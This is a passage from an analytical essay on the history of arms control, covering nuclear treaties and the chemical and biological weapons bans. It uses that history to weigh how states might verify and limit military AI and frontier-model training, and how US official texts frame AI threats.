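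China refuses to join reduction talks with Russia and the United States, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 warheads, against 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, counting retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. But China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). American advocates of a larger force cite the Chinese buildup as a reason to put more warheads on existing missiles and bring empty launchers back into service.

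The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for military use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. SIPRI expects both American and Russian deployments to increase. Washington is also planning Golden Dome, a missile defense system with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion and the kind of project the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. In May 2026, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

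On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Croucher points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the same view 41 years earlier. Their negotiators were already at work in Geneva by then, and the INF Treaty followed two years later.

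## How chemical and biological weapons came to be banned

The nuclear treaties capped arsenals that the great powers meant to keep, but governments agreed to own no chemical or biological weapons at all. The agreement on poison gas took most of a century to reach and came only after a world war had been fought with it. Governments agreed to ban germ weapons sooner, largely because the American government saw little use for them, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history.

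### A ban older than the weapon

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most of the powers present promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had such a shell yet. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused because he did not see why choking men with gas was worse than torpedoing a ship at midnight and leaving its crew to drown. A second conference in 1907 restated an older ban on poison and poisoned weapons.

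On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials argued that the 1899 Hague declaration on poison gas covered shells, not cylinders. Britain released chlorine that September, and soon all the main armies on the Western Front were firing gas shells. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million.

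In the United States, some of the loudest warnings about gas afterward came from its supporters. Chemical companies wanted tariffs against German dyes, and the army's Chemical Warfare Service was trying to avoid abolition. Both told the public that aircraft would soon be able to gas whole cities. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this campaign backfired, because people who believed it wanted gas banned. In securitization terms, the audience accepted the threat but chose a different remedy from the one proposed.

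The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war, but let states keep making and storing both. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to use gas against countries that had not joined or that broke the rule first. The protocol therefore amounted to a promise among its members not to use these weapons first. The US Senate did not approve it until 1974.

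Several states used gas anyway. An American government paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists its use by Italy in Ethiopia, by Japan in China, and by Egypt against Yemeni royalists in the 1960s. In all three cases, the victims had no gas of their own and little protection against it.

### Why armies did not use gas in Europe

Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but none used it on the battlefield in Europe. Scholars have attributed this to fear of retaliation, moral stigma, and the habits of the armed forces.

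One argument is that states held back from using chemical weapons because they feared retaliation. Churchill and Roosevelt publicly threatened to answer gas with gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but one of Hitler's chemical experts told him in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. The expert was wrong, but his advice may have helped to deter Hitler. At a White House meeting in November 1969, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that no country had ever started using chemical weapons against a nation that had them, according to minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014).

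Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, reply that fear of retaliation cannot explain the many wars in which a state could have used gas safely but did not, such as France's in Algeria and the United States' in Korea. They also ask why leaders feared gas in particular, when each side in the Second World War burned the other's cities despite knowing that its own could be bombed in return. They answer that decades of argument had already set gas apart as a weapon that civilized states might not use, which made using it first a momentous decision.

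Their best example is the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. They say the United States faced no threat of retaliation there, but that needs qualifying. Japan had gas and had used it in China, and until Germany surrendered in May 1945, an American gas attack might have given it an excuse to use gas in Europe. That left about three months in which the United States could have used gas with little to fear, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, did suggest it during that time.

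Stigma alone also does little to explain why Hitler did not use gas in battle, since his government was murdering huge numbers of people in gas chambers. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, looked instead at what military organizations were used to doing. He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. The rules protecting merchant crews were at least as clear and as widely accepted as the ban on gas, but Germany and the United States both dropped them early in their wars. Legro argues that navies had come to see unrestricted submarine warfare as something they knew how to do well. Armies had no such confidence in gas, which depended on the weather, contaminated ground they wanted to cross, and slowed the fast offensives that the German army had trained for.

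Price and Tannenwald accept that the armed forces were unprepared, but think the stigma was partly responsible, since officers had little reason to plan around a weapon their governments might forbid. This is plausible, though it is hard to tell how much officers disliked gas because of the law and how much because the wind made it unreliable.

A British decision shows how mixed the motives for restraint were. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted it would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

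In the First World War, both sides had gas and kept using it. After 1918, states used it almost entirely against people who could not reply in kind. Fear of retaliation explains that pattern well, but it explains much less well why gas never became an ordinary weapon in the many wars where one side could have used it freely. Price's account, based on stigma, explains this better. The origin of the stigma is still disputed. *Poison Weapons Taboo* contrasts Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that people evolved an aversion to toxic substances with Price's view that the powerful wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend against.

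### Inspectors and seventy thousand tonnes

The Geneva Protocol did not limit arsenals, and during the Cold War the two superpowers built very large ones. Iraq used gas against Iran and its Kurdish citizens in the 1980s and faced few consequences. By then the United States had begun making new chemical weapons under President Reagan. His successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the program, expecting a worldwide treaty.

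The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle dangerous chemicals. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere, though governments have so far avoided doing this.

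Chemical companies helped design the system. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government on these weapons for decades, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Monsanto and DuPont each lent staff to the negotiations. The companies wanted the public to see the industry as an opponent of chemical weapons and wanted to make sure inspections would not expose their trade secrets.

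On July 7, 2023, the OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had destroyed every chemical weapons stockpile they had declared, a total of 72,304 metric tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States finished last, sixteen years after its original deadline.

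Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, but finding what it left out is much harder. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had since used sarin and chlorine. In 2018, a Russian nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, a year after Russia had supposedly finished destroying its stockpile. In 2023, The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* reported that four countries had still not joined the convention and that four members were suspected of hiding stocks.

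Price (2013) nevertheless thought in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the Damascus attack had strengthened the stigma, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and other governments treated the use of gas as an outrage. He makes a similar point about Iraq in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*. Some people had once defended gas as more humane than bayonets and shells, but Iraq would not even admit to using it.

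The denials show that governments know what others will think of them. But if obeying the rule and secretly breaking it both count as evidence of the stigma, nothing could count against it. How other states respond to violations is a better test, and their record is mixed. They made Syria hand over most of its stockpile, which nobody had made Iraq do in 1988. But they failed to stop later chemical attacks in Syria.

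### Nixon gives up germ weapons

In April 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. By the autumn, officials had set out four options for biological weapons, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defense only. National Security Council staff found in their October summary that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

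The main objections to biological weapons were that they acted slowly and were hard to control. An attack might go unnoticed until people fell ill. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told the November meeting that this might take two weeks, and that American retaliation would need about two weeks more to have any effect. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage by then. Commanders also could not predict how far a disease would spread. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter anyone.

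Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the arsenal. They argued that it cost only about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. At an earlier meeting, recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), their representative also warned that a strict nuclear agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match.

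Meselson had been making a different argument since 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory, he asked why the United States was producing anthrax spores, and an officer told him that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford expensive weapons and most of its enemies could not, so it had a strong interest in keeping a "super cheap strategic weapon" out of the world. If the richest military power showed that germ weapons worked, others would learn from it.

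The officials accepted the premises of this argument. Their summary describes the weapons as relatively inexpensive and within reach of almost any industrial nation, and everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire them before it acquired nuclear weapons. But the summary focuses mainly on military value and political drawbacks, so it is hard to tell how much Meselson's reasoning contributed to the decision.

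On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limit its biological program to defensive research. According to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), it would keep its chemical weapons to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The same officials, facing the same Soviet adversary, treated the two weapons differently in a single document because they thought only chemical weapons were useful.

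Reputation mattered too, most clearly with toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, while Kissinger proposed a compromise that would have allowed only synthetic ones. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper with a section on the president's credibility, which focused on a newspaper's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. In early 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the credibility section was the only part of the paper that mattered to the president.

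Meselson worked almost entirely in private. He says he never published an article calling biological weapons a terrible danger, because he feared that a warning might give somebody the idea. Kissinger made a similar point at the October meeting. He called the biological program's low priority a kind of tacit arms control, since attention from the top can bring a program more resources. Their caution is an argument against securitizing a weapon at all, because calling it a threat to survival also draws attention to its power.

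### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1969, and its draft provided for investigations of complaints but not routine inspections. Some American officials worried that accepting the draft would make it harder to insist on verification in other treaties. William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself anyway. A country that has already decided to give up a weapon loses little by signing a treaty that others might break, and it may gain something if they comply.

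The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed on the first day. Within about two years, its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the 1980s, the Soviet program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible until 1992, when he led a team to the city and found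 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

The Soviet Union seems to have run the program partly because it doubted that the United States had given up its own. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command and later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding a program. Ambitious Soviet biologists had also promised their leaders new weapons to win money for genetics. So far as the disbelief was sincere, the Soviet Union was racing a rival that had left the race, as the United States had raced Germany in the last months of their war.

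Soviet officials would have found the American renunciation hard to check. Nixon's decision allowed research into offensive methods where defense required it, and the Joint Chiefs' representative had told his colleagues that testing a defense meant having the weapons to test it against. Inspections might therefore have both exposed the Soviet program and shown Soviet officials that the American one was over.

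The Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union might build such weapons and that nobody could verify that it was not doing so. That does not mean Nixon was wrong, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons, and matching the Soviet program would have taught more people how to make a cheap weapon without making Americans noticeably safer.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention through a protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. It argued that the proposed checks would not catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The American drug industry's association had opposed factory visits. According to Meselson, Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him after the talks had ended that the company would have welcomed inspectors, since a drug's price has little to do with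 how it is made. Inspecting for germ weapons would have been harder than inspecting for gas in any case. An arsenal of nerve gas runs to thousands of tonnes, while Wheeler measured the American stock of germ agents in pounds, and a vaccine plant can use much the same equipment as a weapons plant.

Meselson still thinks that a treaty without verification is better than none. He repeats a Soviet negotiator's argument that a ban gives officials a reason to object to a secret weapons program. The negotiator imagined a committee about to approve such a program when somebody from the foreign ministry asks what will happen if the other side finds out. However, the Soviet officials who met in the early 1970s went ahead with a secret program.

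### Who was said to be in danger?

| Decision | Who was said to be threatened, and by what | When that language came |
|---|---|---|
| **Hague declaration, 1899** | Soldiers, by a cruel weapon that did not yet exist | With the limit, and without much alarm |
| **Geneva Protocol, 1925** | City dwellers and civilization, by gas from the air | After gas had been used, but before the limit |
| **Nixon's renunciation, 1969** | In private, American interests, by a weapon of little use that others could copy. In public, mankind, by its own inventions | The private reasons came before the decision and the public ones with it |
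| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | "All mankind", by the weapons themselves | After the United States had already stopped |
| **Soviet biological program, from about 1973** | The Soviet state, by a supposed secret American program | After the ban, as a reason to break it |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | "All mankind", by the weapons themselves | Decades after states had first agreed not to use gas |

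Sears counted the biological convention as a partial success for the protection of humanity, but the order of events makes it doubtful that appeals to humanity caused the American part of it. Nixon told the public in the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". A week earlier, his advisers had privately discussed incubation periods, stockpiles and public relations. Meselson was right when he wrote to Nixon the day after the announcement that the decision served both the country and all mankind, but he had spent six years arguing for it on the ground that it served the country.

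Moral language may still have had an indirect effect. The officials who listed the options in 1969 said that keeping a full biological arsenal would do unacceptable political damage. It would have done so because other governments and many Americans already regarded such weapons as illegitimate, a view the Geneva Protocol had helped to establish. Without that view, a cheap program that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep might well have survived the review.

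## Which conditions made restraint possible, and whether AI meets them

The United States gave up germ weapons that its officials considered nearly useless, but it also signed treaties limiting missiles that they valued highly. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that such decisions depend on whether states want a limit and whether the limit can work. Whether they want one depends on how useful the weapon is and how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. For it to work, the rule has to be clear, armies have to be able to obey it in war, and states need some way to check on each other. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

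In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but within decades European armies were using them widely. Japan's rulers had more success restricting firearms. From 1607 they moved all gunsmiths to one city and approved very few orders, and the country largely did without guns for about 250 years. The rulers controlled every supplier and had already defeated their rivals at home.

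The table sets these and the earlier weapons cases against eight conditions that might explain restraint.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest or replaceable military value** | The American renunciation of germ weapons; the ban on lasers designed to blind | The INF Treaty, which scrapped missiles that both sides valued |
| **Mutual vulnerability** | No gas on European battlefields in the Second World War; the ABM Treaty | Nuclear arsenals that kept growing long after each side could destroy the other |
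| **Rough parity** | SALT, once the Soviet Union had caught up | The 1963 test ban, when the United States was well ahead |
| **Limits that states can check without exposing other secrets** | The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, SALT, the INF Treaty | The 1991 withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, which had no inspections |
| **Few suppliers** | The US-Soviet treaties; Japan's firearms | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state joined |
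| **Experts whom both sides trust** | The ABM Treaty | The failure of atomic control in 1946, despite the scientists' support |
| **Stigma** | The rarity of gas attacks since 1918; the non-use of nuclear weapons | German gas in 1915, sixteen years after the Hague declaration |
| **A shock** | The Geneva Protocol after the First World War; the test ban after the Cuban crisis | Hiroshima, which an arms race followed |

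Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, but states can give up a weapon that is still useful. Most armies do without gas, even though it forces enemy soldiers into masks that slow them down and spoil their aim. Banning blinding lasers was easier because armies could keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Governments can also disagree about a weapon's value, as the Soviet germ program showed.

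Mutual vulnerability and stigma have done more to stop armies from using weapons than to stop states from building them. Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation in kind matters far more than whether an agreement is legally binding. That fear can deter a state from using poison gas, but it also gives each state a reason to stockpile it. A limit on training AI models would restrict building rather than use, so the history of poison gas is less encouraging than it first appears.

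The evidence on parity is mixed. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that every bilateral strategic arms agreement was made either between equals or after one country accepted a disadvantage because it could not win the competition. The 1963 test ban is only a weak exception, since it let the United States and the Soviet Union keep developing warheads through underground tests. In the 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a disadvantage, with three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States and to Britain. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons states sign treaties, and finds that Nixon's negotiators pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. A stronger state may therefore propose a limit to protect its lead, which gives a weaker state good reason to be suspicious.

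Shocks are the least reliable condition. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the false alarms and technical failures of the Cold War made governments much more willing to negotiate. Political change at home may matter as much as shocks do. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise before the INF Treaty would be an example.

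### The price of letting inspectors in

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is therefore incomplete in their view. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned.

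Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Suppose that a secret attempt to build a weapon costs k and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability t. A successful attempt is worth W more than being caught and punished. Honest behavior earns a reward of up to R, which the state loses if its attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes visible, or if it is caught. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can hold if

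[s + t(1 − s)]R ≥ sW − k

Suppose s is 0.1, R is 10 and k is 1, all arbitrary numbers. If W is 60, the other state must detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts. If the weapon is more valuable and W is 90, it must detect at least 78 percent. If any monitoring able to detect more than 60 percent would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, an agreement is possible when W is 60 but not when W is 90.

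If monitoring revealed only cheating, some level of it would always be enough to sustain an agreement, however tempting the weapon. This would be true even of a weapon that one state could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly, because without an agreement the slower state would face the same danger and also have to pay for an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman distinguish closed deals, which states can check with their own spies and satellites, from open deals, which they can check only with the other side's cooperation. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 were closed deals. Battleships took years to build in yards that anyone could watch, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed them, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France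 might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors had revealed this.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of an open deal that failed. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Postwar investigators thought he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite recordings of his meetings in which Iraqi officials worried about the regime's security.

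The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At the gate of a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

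The documents support this theory best for Britain and the United States, whose officials wrote down what they feared inspectors would see. Soviet records are much thinner. Domestic politics also mattered more than the model implies, as in the dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties mainly because this trade-off rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them.

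### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but this causes much more trouble for some treaties than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined twenty-four technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and attributed the difference to how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who looks at something common will see many other things too.

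| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after about 1970. States agreed on limits with few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. States accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, and satellites after about 1970. States agreed on almost nothing |

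Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The only major agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons show how the problem arises. In the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned toward space stations, which required docking maneuvers. These made military uses harder to spot, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify, and that the information revealed by cooperative checks could create "an unacceptable risk".

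Nuclear plants can also serve civilian or military ends, but they are separate from most other military activity. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They accepted inspections anyway, because inspectors at a reactor would learn little about the country's army and could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The two studies, which share an author, give different explanations for SALT's success after an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to a change in the rockets themselves. In the early 1960s, missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, but by 1970 missiles were in underground silos and space rockets were not. The Soviet Union also reached parity at about that time, so this case alone is not enough to determine which change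 mattered most.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI is in the dead zone and that efforts to control it face insurmountable challenges. But their study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as one of these. Their conclusion about AI therefore extends their theory beyond the cases they tested. Chemical weapons also give some reason for hope, though gas had only a small role in armies. The chemical industry reaches into much of the economy, and states still agreed to factory inspections.

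### How AI compares

Military AI and the training of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, meet different conditions.

| Condition | Military applications | Training of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest or replaceable value** | For some uses. Others improve almost everything an army does | No. Governments expect large economic and military gains |
| **Mutual vulnerability** | Partly. Each side could retaliate in kind | Disputed. Loss of control would endanger everyone, but a government may expect to avoid it and win |
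| **Rough parity** | Hard to judge, since armies hide their software | Not quite. Mahmood cites estimates of an American lead of six to twelve months |
| **Limits that states can check safely** | Rarely. Outsiders cannot see software, and its owners can change it quickly | Partly. Large computing clusters are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Few suppliers** | No. Many countries can adapt commercial drones and software | Yes for advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished model once its weights are public |
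| **Experts whom both sides trust** | Some | Some, though many work for competing companies |
| **Stigma** | Some, against weapons that choose their own targets | Very little |
| **A shock** | None that has turned governments against these weapons | A modest one in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems |

Scharre and Lamberth think a general ban on military AI would be about as workable as a ban on industrial technology would have been in the late nineteenth century. States did try to limit particular products of industry, such as submarines and poison gas, and sometimes succeeded. They could try to limit particular uses of AI in the same way, but a missile with advanced software may look the same as one without it. Inspectors could examine the code, but the owner could change it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest rules about things that other states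 can see. For example, states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones. States could also agree on how unmanned warships should behave near other vessels.

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that norms can slow the spread of military AI and that organized groups of experts can help start arms control. He was more pessimistic about safety because he expected many of these systems to remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from a system's complexity even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. A treaty that allowed any weapon under "meaningful human control" might be easy to sign, but by this argument it would do little to prevent such accidents.

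Many critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI is software, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not make an agreement on AI more likely.

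### What the computing clusters reveal

The objection that AI is only software is weakest for training frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a data center is rather like a battleship, because a rival can see it being built and has time to react. A study by Mauricio Baker, one of those Hatz reviews, concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

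Satellites can find a data center but cannot show what its chips are doing, so states would need an open agreement. Daley describes one in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. Operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with chip inventories. The chips might also provide cryptographic proof of how they were used without revealing the training method, much as the INF sensor identified banned missiles without exposing permitted ones. The agreement would give each side warning but would not limit what either side built, so it would not count as restraint, though it could make a later limit easier to check.

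Daley expects that solving one problem will often worsen another. Better AI tools could find hidden training runs in the records, but they could also extract more secrets from them. If the two governments shared less to protect those secrets, they would doubt each other more, and domestic opponents of the deal could use those doubts to demand further inspections.

The inventories might also be incomplete. They would probably miss smuggled chips, and chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. According to Mahmood, China makes only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and most of what it uses comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or reaches remotely. This gives the United States a strong hold over the supply, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that export controls may weaken this hold over time by pushing other countries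 to make their own chips.

### What algorithms and usefulness hide

Better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a training run one thirty-second the size would be enough after five years. An agreement with a fixed computing threshold would miss that smaller run. The naval treaties did not have this problem, because nobody could build a battleship with a thirty-second of the steel. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would have to watch many more ordinary businesses.

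A limit on all large training runs would at least avoid the problem of telling military from civilian AI, because it would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but the loss to their economies would have been enormous. Coe and Vaynman's model treats arming purely as an expense, so the savings from stopping help to pay for the agreement. Companies train AI to make money, so an agreement to stop might save much less than it sacrificed, unless both governments thought the danger was very large.

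In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. They think inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data that no state or company would want to share. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems easy to distinguish from civilian ones, perhaps by running them on separate hardware and isolated networks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets.

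Their objection applies much more to examining models than to counting chips. Separate military networks could even make civilian clusters safer to inspect, since inspectors would find fewer military secrets there. But if military clusters were exempt from inspection, a government could train its most powerful models in them.

### Acting before the technology settles

Some advocates want "anticipatory arms control", which would begin before governments and armies come to depend on particular AI systems. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative whose organizers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before early choices limit later ones. The history of rockets suggests that early choices can matter a great deal. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also made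 the missiles easier to count.

Early rules can also fail to cover how a weapon is later used, as the Hague ban on gas shells did when Germany released gas from cylinders instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for new weapons work better when they address a weapon's purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, and leave out technical details that may soon change. A limit on the size of AI training runs depends on such a detail, but the purpose of a general AI model is much harder to define than that of a blinding laser.

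According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to extend the US lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, in the hope that Beijing will accept a poor deal to avoid a worse one. Japan's acceptance of a smaller battle fleet in 1922 gives that plan some support. But Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles only after it had caught up.

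## How official texts describe the threat from AI

Several studies have counted words or themes in official texts to find out whether governments and their advisers present AI as a prize in a contest with a rival, a risk to regulate or a danger to everyone. In the United States, the answer depends heavily on who wrote the text.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells marked passages in their twenty-five texts with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took a first list of codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. They recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255.

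The word pairs are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, which is consistent with the distinction between risk-based and threat-based framing. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". But it also appeared with "risk" 27 times, so the two framings overlap.

The sharpest contrast is between the November 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise Congress and the president, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned 10.67 percent of their codings in the commission's report to "militarization", compared with 1.60 percent in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent of the codings in the report and 20.32 percent in the order, where "risk" alone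 made up 42.24 percent. The two researchers also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

They conclude that security and defense bodies tend to name an enemy, while executive departments tend to write about risks that officials can manage, each in line with its mandate. A few texts had no security framing. In a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development, they found no threat, no hostile power and nothing in need of protection.

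Some of this difference comes from the subject of each text rather than its framing. The highest share for "militarization" that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7 percent, is in a 2020 paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service. The service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress rather than a security body, but a paper on that subject would naturally discuss weapons. "Adversary" is probably a better sign of threat-based framing. It made up 6.21 percent of the codings in that paper and 5.5 percent in the commission's report, a much smaller gap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no test of whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way, so small differences mean little, but a second reader would probably still find a sixfold difference.

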